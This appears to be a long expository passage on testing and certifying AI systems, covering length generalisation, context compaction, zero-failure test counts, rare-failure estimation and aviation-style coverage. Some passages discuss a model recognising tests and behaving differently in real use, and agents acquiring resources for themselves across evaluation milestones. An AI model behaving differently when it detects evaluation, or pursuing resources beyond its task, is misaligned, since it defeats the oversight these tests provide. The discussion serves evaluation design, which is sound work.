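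Wide gaps between tested lengths are also risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro's CorpusQA score fell 29 points, from about 80 to about 51, somewhere between 128,000 and a million tokens. At 500,000 tokens, it should score about 61 if the loss is gradual, but it could score near 80 or near 51 if most of the loss is sudden. The tester should run the next test inside the gap, at about 360,000 tokens, and keep dividing whichever interval still shows a large difference.

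Extrapolation has no measurement at the longer length to correct it. Extending the same assumption of equal losses by one doubling, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, overestimates both question-answering scores by 2 to 3 points. That error is small, but it could be larger at a million tokens, which is five doublings beyond 32,000.

Accuracy that stays flat as inputs get longer can mislead a tester even more than accuracy that falls. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) reports an experiment in which pretrained models learned to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols and were then tested on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% at first, then fell abruptly past a certain length, which differed between models. A tester who stopped just before that length would have seen almost perfect scores and missed the drop.

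### When short inputs determine long ones

Extrapolating to every length requires the regularity hypothesis, which says that a system that is correct on inputs up to some size is correct on inputs of every size. Researchers on length generalisation study when training on short texts produces a model that satisfies this hypothesis. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that the hypothesis holds for a large class of tasks, assuming an idealised way of learning.

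The class contains every task that a single idealised transformer with an unlimited window can solve at all lengths, provided that its position encodings repeat after a fixed number of tokens and its attention otherwise depends on distance only within a fixed range. C-RASP, the small language described in the section on finite test sets, can express many of these tasks, such as checking whether a text has more a's than b's or whether its brackets balance. Copying arbitrary text and adding numbers of any length are outside the class.

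The learner works through larger and larger windows. For a window of n tokens, it picks one of the simplest transformers that reproduce the correct behaviour exactly on every input of up to n/2 tokens. Fewer layers, smaller weights and less attention between distant positions all count as simpler. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any task in the class, once the window is longer than some length N₀, the chosen transformer is right on every input that fits in the window, including inputs twice as long as any used to select it.

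The proof depends on the preference for simplicity, which leaves only finitely many algorithms that the learner could ever choose. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the learner discards that algorithm once it has seen inputs of that length. Eventually only correct algorithms remain, but the proof gives no way to calculate N₀.

In the two-state document from the section on finite test sets, one input toggles protection, so whether the document is protected depends on whether the number of toggles is odd or even. This rule is outside the C-RASP class. Replacing the toggle with separate commands to protect and unprotect makes the state depend on the latest command that was not an edit, which is also outside the class. A user's standing instructions have the same form whenever the latest one overrides those before it.

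Huang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The models generalised to the longer inputs only on the 13. The models also copied longer strings well if no symbol was repeated, but struggled otherwise. One way to copy is to find the current word in the original and write the word after it. This fails in a contract where "the Supplier shall" appears 30 times, each time followed by a different word.

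### How long the short inputs must be

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) looked for a string length that could be calculated in advance from the complexity of the task. Their learner sees the correct answer for every string up to that length and picks the simplest hypothesis that fits those answers.

| Task | Known limit on its complexity | Length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
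| Finite automaton | c states | 2c − 2 |
| C-RASP, one layer | Precision T | In proportion to T² |
| C-RASP, two layers with restrictions | Precision T and K attention heads | A power of T that grows with K |
| Context-free grammar (rules for nested structures) | Length of the grammar | No computable bound |

In the first row, strings of up to 198 symbols are enough for an automaton with 100 states, but the learner must see every one of them. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 8 × 10^59 such strings.

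Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, explain why short texts can sometimes stand in for long ones. Suppose that a model's output depends only on the proportions of different words. A text with 600,000 a's and 400,000 b's then gives the same output as one with three a's and two b's. If the model is right on the short text, and the right answer also depends only on proportions, it must be right on the long one. Their proofs construct such a short substitute for any long text, with a small error allowed. For one-layer transformers with limited precision, a sufficient length is of the order of

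max(2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷V⁶τ² ÷ ε²)

where p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between unequal attention scores, L a measure of the size of the weights, Δ the period of the position encodings, V the vocabulary size, τ the range of local attention and ε the permitted error. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, V⁶ alone is 10^30. A much shorter length may be enough in practice, but a tester can't rely on that without another argument.

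Izzo and colleagues also show that a guarantee about average error requires short and long texts to resemble each other. If short texts use one set of words and long texts another, good results on the short ones imply nothing about the long ones. Real contracts come close to this, because a 200-page agreement has schedules, annexes and cross-references that a two-page letter lacks. Tests made by cutting down long contracts or padding short ones hide this difference.

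*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* implies that a few long examples can be more useful than many short ones. Suppose a fault appears only after all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, while a random string of 75 letters does so about 92% of the time. The longer test is five times the length but about 300,000 times as likely to expose the fault. The paper's results are about training, but by the same reasoning, a test suite with some long sessions is better than one with only short ones.

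### Why these theorems do not certify a model

Real language models learn differently from all of these learners. They are trained on a sample of texts, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the simplest network that fits the sample. In the experiments that *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* reviews, models trained on lengths up to 40 or 50 sometimes still performed well at lengths of 150 or 500, but they always got worse eventually, even though they were large enough to represent the correct solution. Larger models did not reliably do better. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters that had learned to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones.

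The mathematical models are also simpler than real transformers. Huang and colleagues cover transformers with absolute position encodings or none. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* leaves out position encodings and gives no realistic numerical bounds for particular models, mainly because its constants depend on how many different numbers the hardware can represent. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) drops the restriction to a fixed vocabulary and lets the vocabulary grow with the input, much as a longer contract defines more terms. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) warns that failures in small models trained from scratch might not carry over to large pretrained ones.

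A certificate would also need a formal description of the task, and summarizing a contract fairly has none. The theory is more useful for choosing tests. It predicts trouble with copying repetitive text and with tracking a changing state, so each should have its own test cells at several lengths.

### When the assistant summarises old text

The summaries that replace older turns in long sessions are a form of compaction, which can also mean dropping text outright. The summariser is another component to test, and so is the rule that decides when it runs and what it reads. *FrogNano* (2026) describes such a rule for a small coding agent. Compaction starts when the history reaches a fraction ρ of a window of W tokens. The summariser's instructions and the summary itself must also fit in the window, so the history it reads can have at most

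W − P − 0.2W

tokens, where P is the length of the instructions. If the history is longer, the software removes the oldest turns first.

Suppose W is 100,000, P is 500 and ρ is 0.9. Compaction starts at 90,000 tokens, but the summariser can read only 79,500. At least 10,500 tokens of the oldest conversation are dropped before summarisation, and they may include a request not to change clause 4. With ρ at 0.75, nothing would be lost at this step. Tests of the summariser alone would not reveal the problem, because it never receives the missing turns. A tester should therefore run sessions that end just below and just above the trigger, as with the courier's 10-kilogram limit.

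Some loss is unavoidable, because different histories can produce the same compacted text, as *KVMem* (2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500,000 possible histories of 100,000 tokens but only 10^10,000 possible summaries of 2,000 tokens, so each summary would have to stand for 10^490,000 histories on average.

This creates an unusual cell. Unless the assistant can look up the original text, all histories in the cell are certain to give the same distribution of outputs. The specification may still require different outputs for different histories, as with the forgotten request about clause 4.

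*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) stresses that the summariser also has to work without knowing what the user will ask next. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* argues that developers can't safely drop the middle of a long text just because models use it poorly, since it may still contain the answer.

In long sessions, the assistant summarises its own summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes each summary as the agent's only record of the history it replaced and as an input to the next summary. If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each round, and the rounds are independent, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten. The rounds may not be independent, because an instruction that the first summary states prominently could be more likely to survive later rounds. A test with only one round cannot show whether they are independent.

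Whether an instruction survives compaction also depends on where the user or developer puts it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which tests compaction as a separate component, keeps the system prompt and the original task word for word and compresses only what follows. Under that arrangement, an instruction in the system prompt would survive any number of rounds, but the first round might remove the same instruction if it were in the tenth message.

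*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test of whether side constraints, such as the request about clause 4, are retained and followed after compaction. Retention and compliance can fail separately and need different repairs. A tester can check both with pairs of histories that differ only in one instruction. After compaction, the tester checks whether the retained texts still differ in the right way, and then whether the assistant behaves differently when the user asks for an edit that the instruction forbids. Testing ten kinds of instruction, each in the system prompt and in the conversation, after one round of compaction and after ten, requires 40 pairs, or 80 sessions before any repetition.

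## How many tests support a claim about failure rates

Eighty test sessions can reveal that a summariser loses instructions, but if all 80 succeed, the tester has learned little about how rare such losses are. Even if the sessions were a random sample of real use, a summariser that loses instructions in 3.7% of sessions would have about a 5% chance of passing all 80.

### Counting tests without a failure

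Suppose that each test takes an input at random from the operational profile, independently of the other tests, and that the system's failure rate is p. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean tests that a system with failure rate p would pass them all with probability at most δ = 0.05:

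(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3 ÷ p at 95% confidence. The last column below applies the claim to a system that people use a million times a day.

| Claimed failure rate is below | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
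| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 1 |

A tester who runs 299,572 tests without a failure therefore still can't rule out nearly ten failures a day.

The 95% describes the test procedure, in which a system that fails at a rate of one in 100,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing all 299,572 tests. If a company tests 20 such systems, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck, so a clean record means little if the company releases one that passed. The test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in a million uses, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least one test.

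If the tester allows one failure, the same claim needs about 474,000 tests. The tester must decide this before testing. Someone who plans 299,572 tests and extends the run to 474,000 only after seeing a failure gives a system at the 1-in-100,000 limit two chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly accepting it from 5% to 7.6%.

Running this many tests is often affordable for single requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used about 1,800 tokens per tested answer, including those for a second model that judged it. At that rate, 299,572 tests take about 540 million tokens. Human checking costs far more. At one minute per answer, one person would need 25 working years to check three million answers.

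### Rates too small to test

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that people demand of life-critical software. A figure often quoted for aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, supporting a claim of that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

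Tests without a failure support a claim that a system fails less than once in a given period only if they number about three times the system's uses in that period. For the system with a million uses a day, a claim of less than one failure a year needs about 1.1 billion tests.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that a tester starts out treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, each rate keeps a weight proportional to e^(−λt), and the chance of another s hours without a failure works out as

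t ÷ (t + s)

If a system has run for a month without failing, the chance that it runs for another month without failing is only 50%. To be 99% confident that it won't fail in the next day, the tester needs 99 days without a failure. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can start from a more favourable assumption, but then much of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

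If a system fails only when two programs both fail, its failure rate is the product of theirs, provided their failures are independent. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 uses would then give a rate of one in ten billion. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm this independence without measuring how often both programs fail together, which takes about as many tests as measuring the system's tiny failure rate directly. The same problem arises when one language model checks another's work, since the two may share training data and make the same mistakes.

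### How much behaviour is still unseen

Failures may also come in types that the tests have never shown. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates how often they will appear:

chance that the next test shows a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of tests)

Suppose that a tester runs 10,000 randomly chosen requests and finds 40 failures of 15 types, 8 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next request fails in a new way is about 8 ÷ 10,000, or 0.08%. This is because any of the 10,000 requests was equally likely to come last, and 8 of them failed in a way that no other request did.

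With a million uses a day, that means about 800 failures a day of types that didn't appear in the tests, out of about 4,000 in total. The tester can't learn from the estimate whether these 800 are of one type or hundreds, or whether any would be disastrous.

A tester can use the estimate as a stopping rule by testing until it falls below a chosen level. The rule fails if no type has occurred exactly once. For example, after 100 tests without any failure, the estimate for new failure types is zero, but a failure rate of almost 3% is still consistent with the results at 95% confidence. The tester therefore also needs the zero-failure bound.

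The result also depends on how finely the tester divides behaviour into types. In the ResNet-50 experiment described earlier, 5,000 images produced 4,999 different patterns of neuron activity. Only one pattern occurred twice, so the method would estimate a 99.96% chance that the next image produces a new one. That estimate is probably accurate, but it doesn't help the tester decide when to stop testing.

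In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a related result to study gaps in what a model has learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one not yet trained to be an assistant) to invent at least 20% of birthdays. This predicts one kind of failure before any testing, but it can't be used to decide when to stop testing.

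### A bound from learning theory

Another stopping rule sets the number of tests in advance. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) ask how many random tests it takes before further tests add little code coverage. They treat this as a learning problem in which the tests are examples. The pattern to be learned records whether tests always, never or sometimes run each item of code. With k items, there are 3^k possible patterns.

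The bound extends the zero-failure calculation to many hypotheses at once. A pattern that a new test would contradict with probability more than ε survives m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With 3^k patterns, the chance that any such pattern survives is at most 3^k × e^(−εm). Keeping this below δ requires

m ≥ (k × ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Walkinshaw and colleagues work through a program that classifies triangles and has 16 blocks of code, one of them unreachable. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 199 tests. In their run, the line for equilateral triangles was the last to be covered, at test 112.

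The bound was also tested on 7,198 Java classes. For 99.7% of the classes that ran successfully, statement coverage differed by no more than ten percentage points between suites of the calculated size and suites twice as large. Mutation scores were similarly stable for 99.6%. In simulator tests of a self-driving program, coverage barely changed beyond the bound in any of the 32 files reported. But doubling a suite is a weak check for rare behaviour, because both suites will probably miss a branch that only one input in a million reaches.

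The bound is also easy to misread. It limits the chance that the next test does something new, but Walkinshaw and colleagues interpret ε as a limit on the share of statements left to cover. These limits can be very different if a rare condition guards a large block of code, a case they recognise as a problem. In their triangle example, if the sides are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, only one triangle in 10,000 is equilateral. The bound is still 199 tests, but 98% of suites that size never run the equilateral line.

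For the contract assistant's list of 555 items for multi-turn use, the same formula gives 6,121 random sessions when ε and δ are both 0.1. Reducing ε to 1 in 100,000 and δ to 0.05 raises this to 61 million, about 200 times the zero-failure figure, because the bound has to exclude every wrong pattern, not just one failure rate. The bound also requires sessions from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply when a tester chooses each session to fill a gap left by the previous ones, which is the sensible way to cover the list.

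### Sampling where failures are common

A tester who knows where failures occur can measure a low rate with far fewer tests. Suppose the contract assistant converts amounts from 100 equally common currencies and fails on 10% of requests involving Swiss francs but on no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random requests should produce about one failure, too few for a good estimate.

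Importance sampling tests the suspect inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. If P is the probability of an input in use and Q its probability in testing, each failure counts as P ÷ Q failures:

estimated rate = (1/n) × (sum of P ÷ Q over the failures)

If half the tests use Swiss francs, Q is 0.5 and P is 0.01, so each failure counts as 0.02. In 1,000 tests, about 50 fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. Random testing would need about 53 times as many tests to give an equally precise estimate. This resembles partition testing with extra tests in a suspect cell, except that the weights are used to estimate the overall failure rate.

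But the other 99 currencies now share only half the tests, so an unsuspected fault in one of them is harder to find. If Q were zero for some currency, the tests could never reveal its faults, and the estimated failure rate would be too low, with nothing in the results to show it.

### The five-nines study

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) automate the search for suspect inputs. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers built nine templates from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One template describes a juggler with 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and asks how many blue golf balls there are if 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. Changing the names, objects and numbers gives roughly 100,000 problems per template, and a formula gives the right answer to each.

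The experiments used three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A run counts as a failure if a majority vote over several answers to the same problem is wrong or tied. Each experiment resampled from a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per problem rather than generating new ones.

The failures were far from evenly spread. In three cases, a single value accounted for more than 80% of them:

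| Model | Value | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1 cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% | Converts cups to teaspoons without being asked |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% | Takes 2/7 of 84 to be 12 instead of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A field of 35 units of area | 81% | Multiplies 35 by 43 incorrectly |

Testing each value once would still be a poor way to find these faults. The fraction 2/7 is one of 31 fractions in its template, and the reported failure rates imply that only about 1–4% of problems containing 2/7 led to a failure, depending on the number of votes.

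Kim and colleagues find suspect values with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Give every value of every parameter the same probability and run between 500 and 100,000 problems.
2. Take the failures, weight them by P ÷ Q, and calculate how common each value is among them.
3. Move the sampling probabilities one-tenth of the way towards those shares.
4. Repeat this for ten rounds in all.
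5. Mix the result with uniform sampling, which makes up 10%, 30% or 50% of the mixture, so that no problem has zero probability.
6. Estimate the failure rate from a weighted sample, reusing the earlier runs where possible.

They then compare the number of runs with what uniform sampling would need for an equally narrow confidence interval. These are some of the results with 10% uniform sampling:

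| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Estimated failure rate | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 times |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.31% | 17 times |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 times |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss, objects on trays | 24 | 0.11% | 4.6 times |
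| Gemini, popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | None |

Larger votes usually increased the gain because they remove occasional mistakes and leave the problems that a model gets wrong consistently. They also change the system under test, so a failure rate measured on votes of 16 doesn't apply to a user who receives a single answer from Gemini. The reported reductions count problems, not answers, and each run requires as many answers as the vote contains.

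The factor of 156 is the best result in the study. It fell to 85 and 83 when uniform sampling made up 30% and 50% of the mixture, and most of the other gains were below ten. Kim and colleagues calculated gains only for settings in which close to 99% of the confidence intervals contained the true rate. They could check this because they had estimated that rate from a billion resampled votes. A tester with a new system doesn't know the true rate, so they might choose a setting whose intervals are too narrow.

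The study shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in reliability. On the fish problem, with 16 answers per vote, the failure rates per 100,000 were about 25.4 for gpt-oss, 32.8 for Gemini and 61.4 for Qwen. But the lowest failure rate it measured was 17 in 100,000, well short of five nines, which allows 1 in 100,000. In ten of the 27 combinations of model and template, the researchers saw no failures in votes of eight. For cases without failures, they give an upper limit of 0.53 in 100,000, based on a million resampled votes. But resampling the same stored answers adds no new evidence. One independent vote on each of 100,000 problems, with no failures, would support an upper limit of 5.3 in 100,000, which is ten times higher.

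The method learns a separate probability for each value of each parameter, so it needs inputs that can be described by a list of parameters and values. It works best when single values cause failures. If a fault needs a particular pair of values, raising their probabilities separately also produces many harmless combinations. A tester could build a template with such parameters for "convert the amount in clause 7 from Swiss francs to euros", but not for every request that users might make about their own contracts. The estimated failure rate would also apply only to the template's distribution, unless the tester replaced the uniform P with the frequencies in actual use.

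These templates are also small enough to test completely. The fruit-harvest template has 81,000 problems. Reaching the precision behind the factor of 156 would take about 100 million uniform draws or 660,000 draws with the new method, and even the smaller number is enough to try every problem several times. The reduction in draws matters in practice only if it carries over to parameterised domains too large to test completely, which the study did not test. Kim and colleagues expect smaller gains for single answers and for models whose failures are more scattered.

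### Inputs, outputs or both

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because an input that can cause it does so in only a few runs. Methods for estimating rare failures differ in which of these they measure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a model output a particular token, for probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The output is deterministic for any given input. The method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10^-8 is the product of eight steps with a probability of 10% each. At each step, the method keeps the internal activations that come closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies slightly.

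This method avoids a weakness of searching through texts, which often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of zero. But it varies activations according to a fitted approximation of their distribution, so it may include activations that no real text produces. In tests on models with one, two and four layers, it usually beat the strongest earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The earlier method could do better when underestimates counted more, because it tended to overestimate. Neither method provides a guaranteed upper limit.

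*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) keeps one prompt fixed and studies its possible outputs. These form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of each token is known. The method steers its search towards harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the harmful branches it finds. If it finds three separate branches with probabilities of 20, 5 and 1 in 100 million, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 26 in 100 million. This lower limit is certain if the classifier correctly labels which answers are harmful, even if the search was steered badly.

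A lower limit can prove that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe, because the unexplored branches may contain more harmful answers. For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues use the standard binomial calculation. When a prompt has no observed failures, this gives a slightly stricter version of the zero-failure bound.

Broadwater ran 90 safety-related prompts 100 times each at temperature zero. Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers in 5.4% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 1.3%. Repeating a prompt helps find unstable answers but reveals little about other prompts. Even if all 9,000 runs had passed, the tester could not have ruled out that 3.3% of similar prompts nearly always fail, because only 90 were tested. If 9,000 different prompts had been run once each and all had passed, the tester could have put an upper bound of 0.033% on the average failure rate.

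Jones and colleagues (2025) use small samples of prompts to forecast failures among the much larger number that a deployed model will receive. Nazeri and colleagues object that such forecasts have no guarantee and focus on the choice of prompt, not on the randomness of the answers. A company can still use a forecast to spot a likely problem, but the forecast, like a score extrapolated to longer texts, depends on a trend continuing beyond the data.

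| Approach | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New random input for each test, run once | Inputs and outputs | Upper limit with stated confidence |
| Kim and colleagues | Inputs from a template, and outputs combined by vote | Estimate with an approximate confidence interval |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Estimate |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Outputs for one prompt | Certain lower limit, and an upper limit with stated confidence |
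| Broadwater | Mainly outputs, for 90 fixed prompts | Estimate |
| Jones and colleagues | Mainly inputs | Forecast |

### Long tasks

For a long task, the tester has to decide whether a "use" is one turn or a whole session. Suppose a company wants to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of 20-edit sessions contain a failure. It could test 299 complete sessions, or 5,980 edits, without a failure. If failures in different edits were independent, it could instead test 5,962 separate edits, only 18 fewer. Complete sessions are the better choice because they can also reveal failures caused by damage from earlier edits.

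The calculation is different when harm occurs only if several steps succeed. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that might complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones, start the agent just before each one and record whether it gets through. If it never does, the result is a "clean sheet". Because success is the bad outcome here, a clean sheet corresponds to a series of tests without a failure.

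What a clean sheet shows about later risk depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. If it has to start again from the beginning, it needs an unbroken run of successes. If it keeps its progress, the successes can come at any time. With k milestones, each with a small success probability p, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is roughly

B × p^k if every failure resets the agent, or (B × p)^k ÷ k! if it keeps all its progress

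Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to published results in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. An agent with an 8.8% chance at every milestone would produce 40 such failures 2.5% of the time, so the record can't exclude that rate at 97.5% confidence. If every failure resets the agent, the record supports a claim that the chance of completion stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only ten. (Each attempt here is at a single milestone.)

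The gap widens with more attempts. At 8.8% per milestone, an agent with 100 attempts has less than a 0.6% chance of completing all four milestones if failures reset it, but about a 98% chance if it keeps its progress. An agent that can save files or reuse a password it has found is closer to the second case, so evaluators should not assume a reset unless they know that the environment erases everything.

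The number of tests required changes just as much. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, limiting the risk over a million attempts to 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,200 clean responses with a full reset and 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use is never higher than in the test, whatever happened earlier. Evaluators cannot check this from the evaluation. Suppose an agent gets everything right in 10% of campaigns, perhaps because of a lucky choice of strategy, and nothing right in the others. Separate tests would give a 10% success rate at each of two milestones, suggesting a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the real chance is 10%. The agent might also find a route that avoids the milestones.

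### When the sampling assumptions fail

The test counts given so far are valid only if the sample is suitable, the oracle is reliable and the system behaves in use as it did under test. If any of these conditions is not met, more tests of the same kind may not help.

Tests are often less independent than they look. Runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and Broadwater notes that server conditions can also affect many answers at once. A common correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ measures how similar the results are for the same prompt. With 90 prompts, 100 runs each and a ρ of 0.2, the 9,000 runs are equivalent to about 433 independent runs. A tester can estimate ρ from the results if there are enough failures, but not if every run passes.

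The way people use a system can also change after testing. Suppose that 1% of a company's contracts are in two languages, and that the assistant fails on 0.1% of these and never on the others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the company expands abroad and the share of two-language contracts rises to 30%, the rate becomes 30 in 100,000, even though the assistant hasn't changed. At a million uses a day, daily failures rise from 10 to 300. Comparing logs with the test sample can reveal such a shift. If no input has become more than c times as common as before, the failure rate has risen by at most a factor of c. There is no such limit on the increase when people search for inputs that cause failures and then send them repeatedly.

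An imperfect oracle weakens the claim further. If the oracle catches 90% of failures, whatever their type, the tester needs about 333,000 tests instead of 299,572. If it always misses one type, such as a wrong figure in an otherwise tidy ledger, no number of tests will reveal it. People must also check the oracle's false alarms, about 3,000 of them if it wrongly rejects 1% of good answers.

The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater's Gemma model had about four times as many failures as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted, 11 times as many when failures to refuse also counted, and 2.5 times as many when gibberish counted too. All three comparisons used the same answers. A company that chooses its definition after seeing the results can therefore make a system look much better.

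The model must also stay the same. If a developer repairs a fault that the tests found, the count of clean tests should start again from zero, because the repair may have introduced another fault. Earlier results can count towards the new version only if there is some reason to think that the change did not affect them. If a system is updated weekly and used a million times a day, each version gets only seven million uses. Seven million uses without a failure would support a failure rate below about 1 in 2.3 million, but the developer would have that evidence only when the version was about to be replaced.

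The hardest assumption to check is that the system behaves the same in use as it does when it can tell it is being tested. Even ordinary software can break this assumption. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and applied full pollution controls only during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would also have shown low emissions. A language model might recognise a test from invented company names, unusually tidy documents or a missing conversation history.

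If a system fails only when it takes a request to be real, and it mistakes 20% of the tests for real requests, only those 20% provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The tester then needs about 1.5 million tests to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the actual percentage, and it may be zero. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests with the users' permission. They can also ask a separate model to distinguish tests from real requests. If it succeeds easily, the system under test may be able to as well, but if it fails, the system might still notice something the other model missed.

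Real use avoids most of this problem because there is no test to recognise. A company could release a system to 1% of its users first. If all users together would use the system a million times a day, this group would produce about 300,000 uses in 30 days, slightly more than the 299,572 needed to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The company would still have to check every output, and any failure would affect a real customer.

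## What coverage can and cannot contribute to certification

A month of clean use by 1% of customers is evidence about one version of a system, used in one way. A buyer or regulator who wants to rely on that evidence has to know which version and which use. A certificate puts this on record, signed by someone who answers for it. For the contract assistant, it might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
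| Named version | Version numbers for the model's weights, system prompt, sampling settings, summariser and tools |
| Stated use | Editing commercial leases in English, with a lawyer reading the result |
| Property | No edit changes a clause that the user has protected |
| Evidence | The tests, their results, the oracle and the code reviews |
| Period of validity | One year, or until anything in the first row changes |

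The claim "The assistant is safe" fills in none of these rows, so nobody could show it to be false. A coverage figure belongs in the evidence row, and it is useful only if it helps show that the system has the property.

### How aviation uses coverage

Civil aviation has made coverage a condition of approval for decades. Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that replaced DO-178B in 2011 and grades software by the harm a fault could do. Level C, the lowest grade that requires any code coverage, requires statement coverage. Level B adds branch coverage, and Level A, for software whose faults could be catastrophic, adds MC/DC.

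Coverage comes late in the process:

1. Engineers write requirements for the software and refine them until a programmer can code from them directly.
2. They link every piece of code to the requirement it implements.
3. Testers write tests from the requirements.
4. They run those tests and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised.
5. They explain and resolve every gap.

A coverage gap can mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose and should be removed. A gap can also come from code that is deliberately disabled in a particular aircraft, in which case the developer must show that it can't run there.

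Hayhurst and Veerhusen explain in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that tests based on requirements show the intended functions work, while code coverage helps to show there are no unintended functions.

The editing function from the section on code coverage illustrates both. Its misplaced bracket stopped owners from editing locked documents, and five tests with full MC/DC missed the fault. A tester working from the requirement "the owner may always edit" would probably try a locked document, and that test would fail. Now suppose the brackets are right, but a programmer has left in a shortcut for debugging:

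```
if owner or (invited and not locked) or user_id = 999 then
    apply the edit
```

No requirement mentions user 999, so the tests based on the requirements all pass, and they also reach full statement and branch coverage. MC/DC requires a pair of tests in which the last condition alone changes the outcome, but the suite has no such pair. Somebody has to explain the gap, and in doing so finds the back door.

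This only works if the tests come from the requirements. A tester who wrote tests by reading the code with the misplaced bracket could see that it refuses an owner's edit to a locked document, put "refused" as the expected result, and report a pass. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that his company measures coverage at Level A only from tests based on low-level requirements. He also explains that the coverage rule exists because testing needs a stopping criterion, and the industry agreed on one. Engineers accept this convention as part of a larger process, although nobody has derived it from a theorem about correctness.

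Level A also requires checks that measuring source code coverage does not provide. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) discusses two of them. A compiler can produce machine code that corresponds to nothing in the source, so engineers must trace the machine code back to the source. They must also examine how components pass data and control to each other, since components that work on their own can still fail when combined.
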